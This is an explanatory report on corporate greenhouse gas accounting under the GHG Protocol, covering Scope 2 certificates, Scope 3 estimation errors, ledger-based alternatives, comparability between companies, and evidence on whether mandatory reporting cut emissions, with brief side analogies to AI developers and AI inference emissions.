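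Brander (2025) points out in *Six things wrong with the GHG Protocol's proposals* that a certificate conveys the attributes of generation but not the electricity itself. A company can buy its power from a coal plant and its certificates from a wind farm, and only the certificates enter the market-based figure. Matching certificates to consumption by time and place doesn't solve this problem, because when wind and gas plants feed the same grid in the same hour, a customer draws on the mix. A company with certificates from one wind farm therefore can't justifiably claim to have used only that farm's power, though it may say that it matched its consumption with certificates.

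Brander expects companies to match the hours when certificates are cheap because existing plants supply plenty of clean power, and to leave the expensive hours unmatched, even though their money might have had an effect there. Investors also discount uncertain certificate income when deciding whether to build. The draft has no incrementality requirement, which would limit certificates to new generation, for example by setting a maximum plant age.

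Supporters can argue that hourly matching would still improve on annual matching. Brander accepts that it might, but says a slightly better method may still achieve little in absolute terms. His remedies include requiring new generation or testing whether a plant depended financially on the certificate income. He also wants companies to report the effects of their actions separately from their inventories. They would use consequential accounting, which estimates how much an action changes emissions compared with not taking it.

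His argument about description is hard to refute as long as companies share a grid. It still allows certificates, provided nobody presents them as a measurement of the electricity a company used. His argument about effects is a forecast, and the Princeton model predicts better results for buyers that match their electricity use with clean power in every hour.

### How choice improves the figure

The rules let the factory lower its market-based figure by using less electricity, by financing a wind farm that would not otherwise exist, or by buying old wind farms' certificates at a dollar each. A certificate from the new farm reduces the figure by the same amount as one from an old farm, so a manager with a target and a budget will tend to buy the cheaper certificates from old farms. The figure then falls fastest through the purchases that do least to reduce emissions. The same incentive arises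 wherever reporters can choose an input that changes the result, as AI developers can with their test setups.

Hourly matching would remove some of the cheapest choices. Publishing both figures instead lets a reader see the 40,000 beside the zero. *Lessons for Scope 2 Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting* (Parsons, 2026) compares the dispute with the one over non-GAAP earnings, which are profit figures that companies adjust outside the standard accounting rules. American regulation allows companies to publish these only if they also show the closest standard figure and reconcile the two. Dual reporting offers a similar safeguard, but it does little good if companies base their targets and advertising claims on the lower figure.

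Standard setters that use the Protocol have begun to choose for themselves what to require. IFRS S2, an international climate disclosure standard, requires the location-based figure and information about contracts instead of a market-based total. SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now, but *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely they match their consumption by the hour.

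GHG Protocol has not settled the matter. It originally planned a second Scope 2 consultation in 2026 and a finished standard in 2027. Scope 2 is now part of the joint standard with ISO, which has been delayed to late 2028. GHG Protocol (2026) proposes that companies report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the impact of their actions in separate statements, so that a good result in one can't offset a bad result in another.

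The market-based statement may itself contain two figures. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the July meeting, records a poll in which a supermajority favoured developing two metrics in principle. One would follow the theory that purchases reduce emissions only if they are matched by time and place and come from new generation. The other would follow the theory that annual matching with wide or no geographic limits draws more money into renewables. Companies could make different claims under each metric. The board has not yet decided whether to require both metrics, make both optional or require only the stricter one. If both are optional, the factory could publish its figure of zero and leave out the 12,000 tonnes.

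## How Scope 3 emissions are estimated and where the estimates fail

Scope 3 emissions come from sources that belong to other companies, so the reporting company can rarely measure them directly and may not know who those companies are. Yet Scope 3 is usually the largest part of an inventory. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) cites research that puts it above 80% of total emissions for most American and Chinese industries.

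### The 15 categories

GHG Protocol published a separate Scope 3 Standard in 2011. It has eight upstream categories, for what a company buys, and seven downstream ones, mostly for what it sells. A truck manufacturer might fill them like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Making the steel and tyres it buys |
| 2. Capital goods | Making its factory robots |
| 3. Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting and refining the fuel it burns |
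| 4. Upstream transportation and distribution | Outside hauliers delivering its steel |
| 5. Waste generated in operations | Landfill for its factory waste |
| 6. Business travel | Flights to meet customers |
| 7. Employee commuting | Workers driving to the factory |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | A rented warehouse, if not already in Scope 1 or 2 |
| 9. Downstream transportation and distribution | Deliveries that its dealers pay for |
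| 10. Processing of sold products | Another firm building its engines into buses |
| 11. Use of sold products | Diesel burned in the trucks it sells |
| 12. End-of-life treatment of sold products | Scrapping those trucks |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Buildings it owns and rents out |
| 14. Franchises | Independent workshops under its brand |
| 15. Investments | Its minority stake in a battery maker |

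Each Scope 3 category has a minimum boundary to limit how far a company must trace its value chain. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, the boundary for purchased goods extends back to the extraction of raw materials. For business travel, it includes emissions from the fuel and power that airlines and railways use, but emissions from building the aircraft are optional. A company may exclude emissions inside the boundary if it discloses and justifies the exclusion.

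Category 11 requires a forecast, because a company counts a product's expected lifetime emissions in the year it sells the product. If a manufacturer expects a truck to run for a million kilometres on 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres, it calculates that the truck will burn 300,000 litres and, at 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, emit 810 tonnes. If it assumed 800,000 kilometres instead, it would report 648 tonnes. An auditor can't check either figure against fuel invoices, because the truck's owner hasn't bought the fuel yet.

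### Why several companies count the same tonne

The haulage company from the earlier examples emits 270 tonnes a year from diesel, which it reports in Scope 1. If a supermarket is its only customer, the supermarket also reports those 270 tonnes, as upstream transportation. So does the refinery that sold the diesel, as use of sold products. The truck manufacturer already reported a forecast of these emissions in the years it sold the trucks. All four companies have counted the same emissions, so adding up their figures would give 1,080 tonnes.

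The GHG Protocol intends this overlap because each of the four can reduce the emissions in a different way. The haulier can plan shorter routes, the manufacturer can build electric trucks, the supermarket can choose a cleaner carrier and the refinery can sell a lower-carbon fuel. If only the haulier counted the emissions, the other three could ignore them with no effect on their own inventories.

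The GHG Protocol forbids counting the same tonne of emissions twice within a single inventory. It also warns against adding up companies' Scope 3 emissions to find a region's total, and it tells companies to settle by contract who owns a reduction that earns credits or money. A Scope 3 figure therefore covers emissions a company is connected with and might influence, but it doesn't divide responsibility for them among the companies involved. The same problem would arise with harm that occurs when customers use an AI model.

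### From supplier data to dollars spent

For the goods it buys, a company can choose among four methods, which run from the most specific to the least:

- Supplier-specific: the supplier provides the emissions of its product, from raw materials to its own factory gate.
- Hybrid: the supplier provides data on its own operations, and the company fills in the rest of the chain with averages.
- Average data: the company multiplies a physical quantity, such as tonnes of steel, by an industry average.
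- Spend-based: the company multiplies the money it spent by the average emissions per dollar for that type of product.

Supplier data is scarce. According to WRI's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting*, a large company can have as many as 100,000 suppliers, and some won't share their data. Even willing suppliers often lack figures for the companies they buy from. Klaaßen and Stoll describe a CDP programme with data from more than 5,500 direct suppliers of 115 large companies. Only a third of those suppliers reported any Scope 3 emissions of their own.

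Supplier data can also mislead. Suppose a supplier emits a million tonnes and has $1 billion in revenue, half from steel and half from software. A customer that spends $10 million provides 1% of the revenue, so it might report 1% of the emissions, or 10,000 tonnes, whichever product it bought. If nearly all the emissions come from steel, the right figure is about 20,000 tonnes for a steel buyer and close to zero for a software buyer. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report on the next standard, proposes to forbid this method for suppliers with such mixed businesses.

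The spend-based method needs only the company's own accounts and a table of emission factors. The factors come from input-output models, which combine statistics on what industries buy from one another with data on what each industry emits. Suppose steelmakers emit 0.6 kilograms for every dollar of steel they sell. They also spend ten cents of that dollar on electricity, and power stations emit 3 kilograms per dollar of electricity, which adds 0.3 kilograms. The model then adds emissions from ore, transport and the suppliers' own suppliers, with each round adding less. If these come to 0.1 kilograms in total, the factor for steel is 1 kilogram per dollar. This approach covers the whole supply chain, whereas a company that collects data supplier by supplier has to stop somewhere.

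Suppose the truck manufacturer spends $10 million on 5,000 tonnes of steel. At 1 kilogram per dollar, it reports 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If the price of steel rises by 20%, it reports 12,000 tonnes for the same steel. If it instead pays the old price to a new supplier whose steel causes a quarter of the emissions, the spend-based figure stays at 10,000 tonnes. The table compares the methods, assuming the first supplier emits the industry average of 2 tonnes per tonne of steel.

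| Method | Original purchase | Same steel, price up 20% | Cleaner steel, same price | Cleaner steel, price up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend-based | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Average data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Supplier-specific | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The spend-based method does worst in the last column, where a manufacturer that pays extra for cleaner steel cuts emissions by 7,500 tonnes but reports an increase of 2,000. Adjusting for inflation would correct for a general rise in prices but not for the premium one supplier charges. Using average emissions per tonne of steel avoids the price problem but still assigns clean and dirty suppliers the same figure.

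### How large the errors are

Companies often take their spend-based factors from models that assume every supplier is in the United States. The EPA maintained one until August 2025. Steve Davis of Stanford and his co-authors compared such models with one that uses emissions data from suppliers' own regions. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them* reports that the American models missed about 2 billion tons in 2023, or 10% of the supply-chain emissions of more than 400 companies. Suppliers in China, where industry relies heavily on coal, accounted for about 973 million tons of the additional emissions. The largest gaps were in energy-intensive manufacturing, such as steel, concrete and electronic components.

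The school likens the 2 billion tons to the annual emissions of Russia or India, but the companies' supply chains overlap, so the total probably counts some tons more than once. The 10% is more useful, although it is an average, and a company that imports Chinese steel will be further off than one that mainly buys American services. The study compares one model with another, so it measures the effect of the American assumption, not how far the estimates are from metered emissions. Davis chairs the science advisory board of Watershed, the company that developed the global model, but he is also working to make a version of it freely available.

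Klaaßen and Stoll examined what 56 large technology companies left out of their emissions reports. The companies, 22 in software and services and 34 in hardware, had all answered CDP's questionnaire in 2019. Klaaßen and Stoll compared each company's own report with its CDP answers, checked every reported category against the minimum boundary, and looked for missing categories. They filled the gaps using the median for similar companies. The companies' reports had omitted about half of the emissions, containing 360 million tonnes against a corrected total of 751 million.

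| Source of the gap | Software and services: addition to reported emissions | Hardware: addition to reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower figure in the company's report than in its CDP response | 60% | 31% |
| Category only partly counted | 19% | 24% |
| Category left out | 20% | 55% |
| Total | 99% | 110% |

The first row reflects inconsistent disclosure rather than a measurement problem. Companies had calculated these emissions and disclosed them to CDP, which shared the full responses only with investors that had signed up, but then published a lower figure in their own reports. By the study's numbers, this explains nearly a third of the missing tonnes. Requiring companies to publish the same figure everywhere would fix it. The omitted categories are harder to fix, and they were often the big ones. Among the companies studied, 43% left out the use of sold products and 30% left out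 purchased goods.

The corrected total is also an estimate. Klaaßen and Stoll treated a missing category as relevant unless the company stated that it had no such emissions, which pushes the total up, and a median of other companies can't reflect the circumstances of a particular one. But these limits are unlikely to explain why the errors are so uneven. The correction raised the median company's emissions fourfold, with individual increases ranging from 0.06% to a factor of 185. For Microsoft, Google and Apple, the gap was below 20%. An investor therefore couldn't correct the figures by multiplying them all by the same number.

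Commercial data providers have also differed in which emissions they count. At the time of the study, MSCI's measure of carbon intensity excluded Scope 3, while Trucost's included emissions from direct suppliers but not from companies further up the chain. Investors using different providers could therefore have had different carbon figures for the same company even if neither provider made an estimation error. The study doesn't measure how far the providers' figures diverged. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) still warns investors that two similar companies in the same sector can report different totals. GHG Protocol did not design the Scope 3 Standard for comparing companies.

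### An example: emissions from AI services

A company that pays for access to an AI model should count the resulting emissions under purchased goods and services. This example is about emissions from AI services, not AI risk. It is useful because such purchases are new and companies are only now working out how to estimate the emissions.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026) compares estimates for a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. The spend-based method gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A second method multiplies the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and that developers use for billing, by modelled electricity use per token, and gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. If the developer supplied emissions per token, the estimate would be 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes. The spend-based figure is too high here because frontier models are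 expensive, so a dollar spent on them pays for less electricity than the average dollar spent in the sector. If a developer sold access below cost or ran its data centres on a dirtier grid, the spend-based figure could be too low.

*Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) finds that spend-based estimates of emissions are 1.7 to 12.3 times a physical estimate, even after adjusting for inflation. Emissions per token differ by a factor of 12 between classes of model and a factor of nine between regions, and spend-based estimates reflect neither difference. In one example, fifty software developers using AI coding tools cause 2.1 tonnes of emissions a year with a mid-range model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier model.

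The physical estimates have weaknesses too. Llopis-Garcia has not tested the method against metered energy, and no major provider publishes the energy its models use per token. Bistline and colleagues find that training accounts for between 32% and 56% of a model's footprint, depending on how many tokens the model will process over its lifetime, a number no frontier developer discloses. Token counts are a better basis for an estimate than spending, but the company still has to guess the emissions per token.

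### Finding the largest sources and tracking progress

Defenders of Scope 3 estimates say they are mainly useful for showing a company its largest sources of emissions. WRI recommends collecting supplier data only for those sources and filling most other gaps with averages. It cites a CDP analysis of 16 high-emitting sectors, in which companies had significant emissions in an average of three of the 15 categories. Rough estimates are often enough to identify those categories. The truck manufacturer might estimate 10,000 tonnes from steel and 200 from business travel. Steel would still be the larger source if its true figure were 5,000 tonnes.

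Davis agrees that perfect supplier data would be better, but thinks companies are unlikely to get it without much stricter regulation than anyone is proposing. He argues that they may as well use better models in the meantime.

Scope 3 has also widened the range of emissions companies take responsibility for. According to WRI, emissions from sold products typically make up 90% of an oil and gas company's total. Without Scope 3, such a company could run its refineries more efficiently, sell more oil and report falling emissions. Companies that outsource, like DHL Express Nordic, could also report low emissions by leaving out those of their contractors.

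The critics' best point is that a figure good enough to rank sources can still be useless for tracking them over time. A 20% rise in the steel figure may reflect a price rise, and the figure may stay flat even when the company switches to a much cleaner supplier. Changing the method can have a larger effect than either. If the company in Bistline and colleagues' example switched from spending to token counts as the basis for its estimate in the second year, its reported AI emissions would fall by about 60% or more with no change in use. It could recalculate the first year the same way only if it had kept that year's token counts.

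The GHG Protocol's *Summary of Scope 3 Proposals* (2024) covers about 100 submissions. Some contributors wanted to phase out the spend-based method and require more data from suppliers. One wanted to ban emission factors from input-output models if comparability was a goal. Contributors disagreed about double counting.

The two sides are largely discussing different uses, and an estimate made for the first is often later used for the second. More than 10,000 companies now have emissions targets validated by SBTi, according to GHG Protocol, and a company must complete an inventory under the Protocol before setting a target. If that inventory is estimated from spending, the company has little way to prove that it met its Scope 3 target by cutting emissions.

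### A ledger in place of estimates

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford proposed an alternative in 2021. *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2025) describes a system of linked ledgers meant to give accurate, comparable and verifiable emissions for any product, from raw materials to the seller's gate. It works like cost accounting. Each company measures its direct emissions, adds the emissions attached to its purchases, divides the total among its products and passes each product's share to the customer who buys it.

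| Company | Tonnes received with purchases | Own emissions | Tonnes passed to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore mine | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Steelmaker | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Truck manufacturer | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |

In the ledger, only one company holds each tonne at a time, and the buyer of the trucks ends up with all 1,100. Under the Protocol, the three companies would report 100, 1,000 and 1,100 tonnes even if they counted only their direct and upstream emissions, for a total of 2,200, twice what they emitted. The ledger would also solve the steel buyer's problem. If the steelmaker cut its own emissions from 900 to 200 tonnes, the manufacturer's figure would fall by 700 regardless of the price of steel.

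SDG News' *Global Business Leaders Launch “Carbon Measures” Coalition* lists ExxonMobil, the Emirati oil company ADNOC and the chemicals maker BASF among the founders of Carbon Measures, a coalition that promotes ledger accounting. The method was still a prototype when the coalition launched in October 2025, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Carbon Measures Coalition Signals Growing Momentum for Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting* (2025). The coalition has since set up an expert panel with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), with Ramanna as a co-chair. ICC's *Mission, Opportunity, and Principles* (2026) shows that the panel still has to design the framework and a plan for its adoption.

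WRI, which co-runs the Protocol and so is not a neutral judge, raises three main objections. The first is that Kaplan and Ramanna's ledger leaves out most downstream emissions, so an oil company would not count the emissions from burning the oil it sells. Kaplan and Ramanna later added energy-use disclosures for some consumer products, but not for products sold to businesses. It is also unclear who would be assigned the emissions once a household buys a car or heating oil.

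The ledger works only if nearly every company in a supply chain takes part, which WRI considers unlikely without a law. A case study of a tyre company covered four of its 200 raw materials, and even these figures relied on estimates. The ledger also has no agreed rules for calculating emissions or dividing them among products, while the Protocol has had such rules for years.

The objection about participation seems the most serious. If a supplier keeps no ledger, its customer has to use averages, and the promised accuracy is lost. People disagree about whether leaving out downstream emissions is a problem or an advantage. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, has compared Scope 3 to holding McDonald's responsible for its customers' weight, according to illuminem's *Exxon-backed coalition sets out goals to fix carbon accounting*. Oil producers have an obvious interest in a method that leaves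 out their largest category of emissions.

That interest doesn't make the bookkeeping wrong. A government that taxes the carbon in imported steel needs to count each tonne of emissions only once, and the ledger suits that purpose better than Scope 3 does. But the ledger would leave out emissions from the diesel that trucks burn, which matter most to a truck manufacturer deciding whether to invest in electric engines. ICC's *Technical Expert Panel on Carbon Accounting* describes the planned system as complementary to existing frameworks.

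### What the revision would change

The GHG Protocol working group's main proposal, which 80% of members supported in a vote, would have companies split the emissions in each Scope 3 category by the type of data used to estimate them. The truck manufacturer would label its 10,000 tonnes from steel as a spend-based estimate, so a reader who saw 12,000 the next year would know to check whether steel prices had risen. The group also considered numerical scores for data quality but preferred this simpler classification. It has so far neither banned spend-based estimates nor adopted the ledger.

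GHG Protocol would not require any particular type of data, and it cautions that data type alone doesn't show how accurate a figure is. It has not yet chosen between two classification schemes. At least one would let a company mark some or all of its emissions as unclassified, which would make compliance easier but let companies with poor data avoid disclosing it.

A second proposal would require companies to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. It is aimed at omissions like those Klaaßen and Stoll found, since a technology company could no longer leave out a large category such as purchased goods. However, to show that the excluded emissions make up no more than 5% of the total, a company must first estimate all its required Scope 3 emissions, using any method it chooses. It could therefore use a rough spend-based estimate to justify what it leaves out.

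The draft would also add a sixteenth, largely optional category for activities that a company earns money from without buying, selling or owning them, such as another firm's manufacture of goods under its licence. Companies would report required and optional emissions separately, so that they don't appear to pollute more just because they report more. If a third party has checked a company's Scope 3 figures, the company would have to state whether the check covered all or only some of them.

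GHG Protocol's standards board has not yet approved these proposals for consultation. They will go into the joint standard with ISO, and the 2011 standard applies until then. The working group's second phase includes the calculation rules for the use of sold products, where the truck manufacturer has to guess how far its trucks will run.

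## Whether the figures can be compared and whether reporting reduced emissions

The Corporate Standard's consistency principle requires a company's figures to be comparable from year to year. The standard does not require them to be comparable with another company's, even though all companies that follow the Protocol use the same three scopes and the same unit. A reader can therefore conclude that a haulier's emissions fell if it reports 300 tonnes one year and 280 the next, but not that a rival reporting 400 tonnes pollutes more.

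Governments work under a stricter rule. The IPCC's guidelines for national inventories list comparability as a separate quality and tie it to shared reporting tables and categories, such as energy and waste. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Subgroup 1, Meeting #4* (2025), a set of slides for the group revising the standard, compares this definition with one from the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for financial statements. The board treats comparability as the goal and consistency as a means to it, and says that like things must look alike and different things must look different. BP's and Shell's figures in 2004 were not comparable by this definition, because one company counted joint ventures by ownership share and the other by operational control.

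GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* states that it is "not designed to support comparisons between companies" based on their Scope 3 emissions. Two companies' totals may differ because of their methods, size or structure. For valid comparisons, companies would have to use the same methods and data, and publish extra information such as emissions per unit of output. The standard leaves it to reporting programmes and industry guidance to increase this consistency and disclosure.

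### Gillenwater's missing principle

Michael Gillenwater of the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, who has trained the experts who review national inventories, argues in *The overlooked mystery of the missing GHG accounting principle* (2022) that this omission undermines the standards, because the point of standardizing anything is to get results that people can compare. An investor who uses emissions reports to choose between two companies assumes that the reports are comparable, but comparability is not a goal of the standards behind them. He would call them "flexible guidance" rather than standards.

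Gillenwater traces the problem to uncertainty about what the figures are for. The IPCC knew that governments would use its guidelines to report under international treaties, so it could write rules for that purpose. GHG Protocol wrote for any company with any purpose, then added a principle of relevance telling companies to serve their readers' needs. He would drop that principle because it can't substitute for deciding how the figures will be used.

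A reader of Gillenwater's essay replied that relevance sometimes matters more than comparability, because a city may learn more by tracking emissions it can influence than by counting everything in a way that matches other cities. Gillenwater answered that such a city is doing an isolated study of its emissions, and he doubted that the study would mean much. He said an inventory doesn't show what a policy changed, so it has little to offer without comparability.

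That answer goes too far, because a trucking company that meters its diesel the same way every year learns whether it is burning less, whatever its rivals do. But Gillenwater is right about investors, who need to know which of two companies emits more and get figures designed for another purpose.

### Three conditions for a valid comparison

Better meters wouldn't make two companies' emissions inventories comparable if the companies were counting different things. *Designing for Comparability* (Jia, Chaudhury and Ranger, 2023), an Oxford working paper, illustrates the problem with the 2016 Olympics. The swimmer Michael Phelps entered six events and won six medals. Alexander Lesun competed in five sports as a pentathlete but won only one medal, because the pentathlon counts as a single event. The medal counts can't show who was the better athlete, and more precise data, such as Phelps's time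 in the butterfly, wouldn't show it either.

Jia and colleagues' first condition is that companies report similar things similarly and different things differently. Inventories don't meet this condition because a reader can't tell whether a difference between two companies' figures comes from their operations or their accounting. The truck manufacturer from the earlier example could report 10,000 tonnes of emissions if it calculated from the weight of its steel, or 12,000 for the same steel if it calculated from spending after a price rise. Jia and colleagues propose that companies publish activity data, such as tonnes of steel, separately from the emission factors they chose.

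The second condition is that figures share a unit that always describes the same phenomenon. The criticism that the tonne of CO2 equivalent fails this condition is overstated for the unit itself, since a tonne of carbon dioxide is physically the same whichever chimney it comes from. The criticism is stronger when applied to the models used to calculate the figures. A tonne calculated from burned diesel describes gas that left an exhaust pipe, while a tonne calculated from dollars spent on steel describes an industry average and may not correspond to any gas that the company's own supplier released. The paper's remedy is to rely on combustion factors as far as possible.

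The third condition concerns categories. A classification has rules that relate its categories to one another, whereas a nomenclature only names them. The paper describes the scopes as a nomenclature and calls for a system that links the categories in time and place, as double-entry bookkeeping links the items in a company's accounts.

Financial accounts and emissions inventories also differ in timing. A manufacturer that buys factory robots spreads their cost over several years in its financial accounts, but counts all the emissions from making them in the year of purchase. Its emissions per dollar of profit can therefore jump in a year when its production was no more polluting than before.

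Few figures in today's inventories would meet all three conditions. The best candidates are Scope 1 fuel emissions from companies that are in the same industry and use the same boundary approach, but outsourcing can still spoil the comparison, as it did for DHL Express Nordic. According to the paper, trillions of dollars of capital may be misallocated as a result. That figure reflects how much money is managed with climate data in mind, and nobody has measured how much of it went to the wrong companies.

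The Oxford researchers also gave GHG Protocol a choice between meeting the conditions that would make inventories comparable and attaching a disclaimer that nobody should use inventories to compare companies.

### What the working group decided

In early 2025, most members of the GHG Protocol subgroup responsible for principles wanted to make comparability a priority, but some warned against making inventories less complete or less accurate to achieve it. According to GHG Protocol's minutes for February 2025, 11 members voted on three ways of including comparability.

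| Proposal | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make comparability an objective | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Make it a required principle | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Make it an optional principle | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Supporters of adding comparability as a principle pointed out that investors and others already compare companies and will continue to. Objectors said that the existing five principles set out what the person preparing an inventory should do, while comparability also depends on what other companies do. Members also thought that making comparability a working principle would require a radical rewrite of the standard.

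Ranking companies by their reported emissions can discourage complete reporting. If a company searches hard for its emissions and a rival doesn't, the careful company reports more tonnes and looks worse. An AI developer that puts more effort than its competitors into eliciting its model's capabilities has the same problem, because its model will appear more dangerous.

Some members also concluded that cutting options wouldn't always help. Where each option serves a clear purpose, they said, the more reliable way to make figures comparable is to make every inventory more relevant, complete, accurate, consistent and transparent. This is a good argument against ranking companies on poor data, but it doesn't address the case of BP and Shell, whose inventories could both have been complete and accurate while covering different sets of operations.

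The group reached a compromise. GHG Protocol's *CS Full TWG Meeting 3* (2025) records that the full working group unanimously backed a draft statement of objectives in July 2025, and that 11 of the 12 standards board members supported it later that month. The draft says that the standard should support "more transparent and comparable reporting". The consistency principle would also cover methods used "across multiple companies where relevant", with no separate principle for comparability. Ten board members supported that change and two abstained.

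The wording is deliberately cautious. GHG Protocol says that perfect comparability may be impossible because companies differ in products, structure and geography, and that it will consider each remaining option case by case. It expects disclosure programmes that use the standard to restrict choice further. How comparable the figures become will therefore depend on specific rules, such as ending the equity share approach and requiring companies to report Scope 3. None of these rules is in force, and OneStop ESG, a trade site, does not expect companies to report under the new standard before 2029.

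### How far data providers agree

Investors rarely read inventories themselves. They buy emissions data from firms such as Bloomberg, MSCI and S&P Global, which collect companies' figures and estimate the missing ones. Researchers have checked whether these providers report the same figure for the same company.

*Corporate carbon performance data* (Busch, Johnson and Pioch, 2020) found that data providers agree more on direct emissions than on indirect ones, and least on Scope 3. Figures taken from company reports were more consistent across providers than the providers' own estimates. The researchers were surprised that neither mandatory nor voluntary reporting schemes improved agreement much. *Corporate carbon emissions data for equity and bond portfolios* (Swinkels and Markwat) later compared four providers and found similar data for Scopes 1 and 2 but substantial differences for Scope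 3.

Busch and his co-authors measured agreement between providers by correlation, which shows whether two providers' figures rise and fall together from one company to the next. If one provider reported twice as many tonnes as another for every company, the correlation would still be 1. In *Discrepancies in Corporate GHG Emissions Data and Their Impact on Firm Performance Assessment*, Papadopoulos used the ratio between each pair of providers' figures, which would reveal the doubling. He found important inconsistencies even in Scope 1. These were smaller than in the other scopes, but large enough that a company's rank could depend on the provider.

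Estimates account for part of the disagreement. Meketa's *GHG An Overview of Consistency Among Data Providers* (2024) surveyed seven providers, using data from December 2021 on the Scope 1 and 2 emissions of companies in a global share index. The companies had reported between 68% and 76% of the figures, and the providers had estimated nearly all the rest.

Agreement among providers shows that outsiders can find a company's figure, but not that different companies' figures are comparable. Two providers can both copy BP's and Shell's totals correctly, and so agree on every number, even though the two totals use different boundaries for what to include.

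MSCI's *The Promise and Limitations of AI in Climate Data* found that 47% of reported Scope 2 figures aren't labelled as location-based or market-based. Without a label, a reader couldn't tell whether a zero for the factory in the earlier example meant that it used no electricity or that it relied on 100,000 certificates. In 8.7% of disclosures, the combined figure for Scopes 1 and 2 didn't equal the sum of the two. MSCI says it makes more than 200 types of judgement call to turn company disclosures into comparable data. It sells that data, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but anyone can easily check for the missing labels.

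### Whether reporting reduced emissions

Reporting emissions might lead companies to emit less even if the figures are poor for comparing them. Managers may notice waste when they measure emissions, and publishing the figures may expose them to pressure from investors or the public. The best evidence on this comes from laws that required only some companies to report.

Britain has required its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at these companies with changes at other European companies. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

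The study used emissions from individual plants covered by the EU's emissions trading system rather than the companies' own inventories. These data are reliable because the system requires independent checks, but the 8% refers only to direct emissions from large European sites, a part of Scope 1. A company that closed a furnace and bought the same material from abroad would appear to have cut its emissions, even though they had only moved to its supply chain.

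Companies in both groups already paid for their emissions under the trading system, and an EU registry already published each plant's total. For these plants, the mandate mainly brought each company's emissions together in a document that shareholders read. An effect of 8% is surprisingly large for this change. But Britain also introduced a carbon price floor for power generation in 2013, so any estimate of the mandate's effect has to separate it from the price floor's.

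In the United States, the effect of reporting can be tested without a carbon price, an advantage that *Determinants and Consequences of Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (Pioch, 2025) emphasizes. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year have generally had to report to the EPA, which began publishing the figures in 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9% after publication. Tomar attributes the reduction to benchmarking, because plant managers could see for the first time how they compared with similar plants. However, the programme has only two years of data from before publication, and cheap natural gas was displacing coal in the same period.

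Yang, Muller and Liang studied American power plants in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021). Plants that had to report lowered their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7%, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies. But companies that owned plants both above and below the reporting threshold shifted emissions towards the plants that didn't have to report, which offset part of the gain. In a study of only the reporting plants, this shift would have looked like a reduction.

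These three studies concern direct emissions from large sites, so they can't show that Scope 2 or Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions. They also don't test the Protocol. The American facilities followed the EPA's detailed rules for each industry, and the British study measured its outcome with data from the trading system. According to Pioch, researchers are still investigating whether and how reporting reduces emissions.

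Tomar's explanation suggests that disclosure works partly because the figures are comparable, since a manager can't benchmark a plant against figures calculated in a different way. But comparability may matter less than this suggests, because British companies could choose their own method, as long as they named it, and the estimated effect was about as large. A disclosure rule for AI risk might therefore change developers' behaviour before anyone had agreed on a method. The American power plants show that developers might also move their riskiest work to wherever the rule didn't apply.

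### Several statements instead of one figure

Much of the difficulty in comparing companies' figures arises because people use a single inventory to track a company's emissions, to reward it for buying clean power and to judge whether its actions helped the climate. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) proposes separate statements for these purposes. The existing inventory would remain as the foundation.

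The factory in the Scope 2 example covers all its electricity with certificates from old wind farms. Suppose it also spends $5 million on a solar farm in another country, and analysts estimate that the solar farm avoids 30,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

| Statement | Intended use | The factory's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | Account for emissions from operations and the value chain | 40,000 tonnes |
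| Market-based inventory | Show the effect of contracts and certificates on the company's allocated emissions | 0 tonnes |
| Impact statement | Estimate how the company's actions changed global emissions | 30,000 tonnes avoided |
| Other indicators | Report progress that isn't measured in tonnes | $5 million for the solar farm |

Under this structure, the factory couldn't subtract the 30,000 tonnes from the 40,000, or publish the zero as if it were a physical quantity. The market-based statement could also cover Scopes 1 and 3, for instance certificates for low-carbon steel or aviation fuel. In July 2026, GHG Protocol reported strong support for the approach and described the first three statements but not the fourth. It had not decided by March which of the new statements to require.

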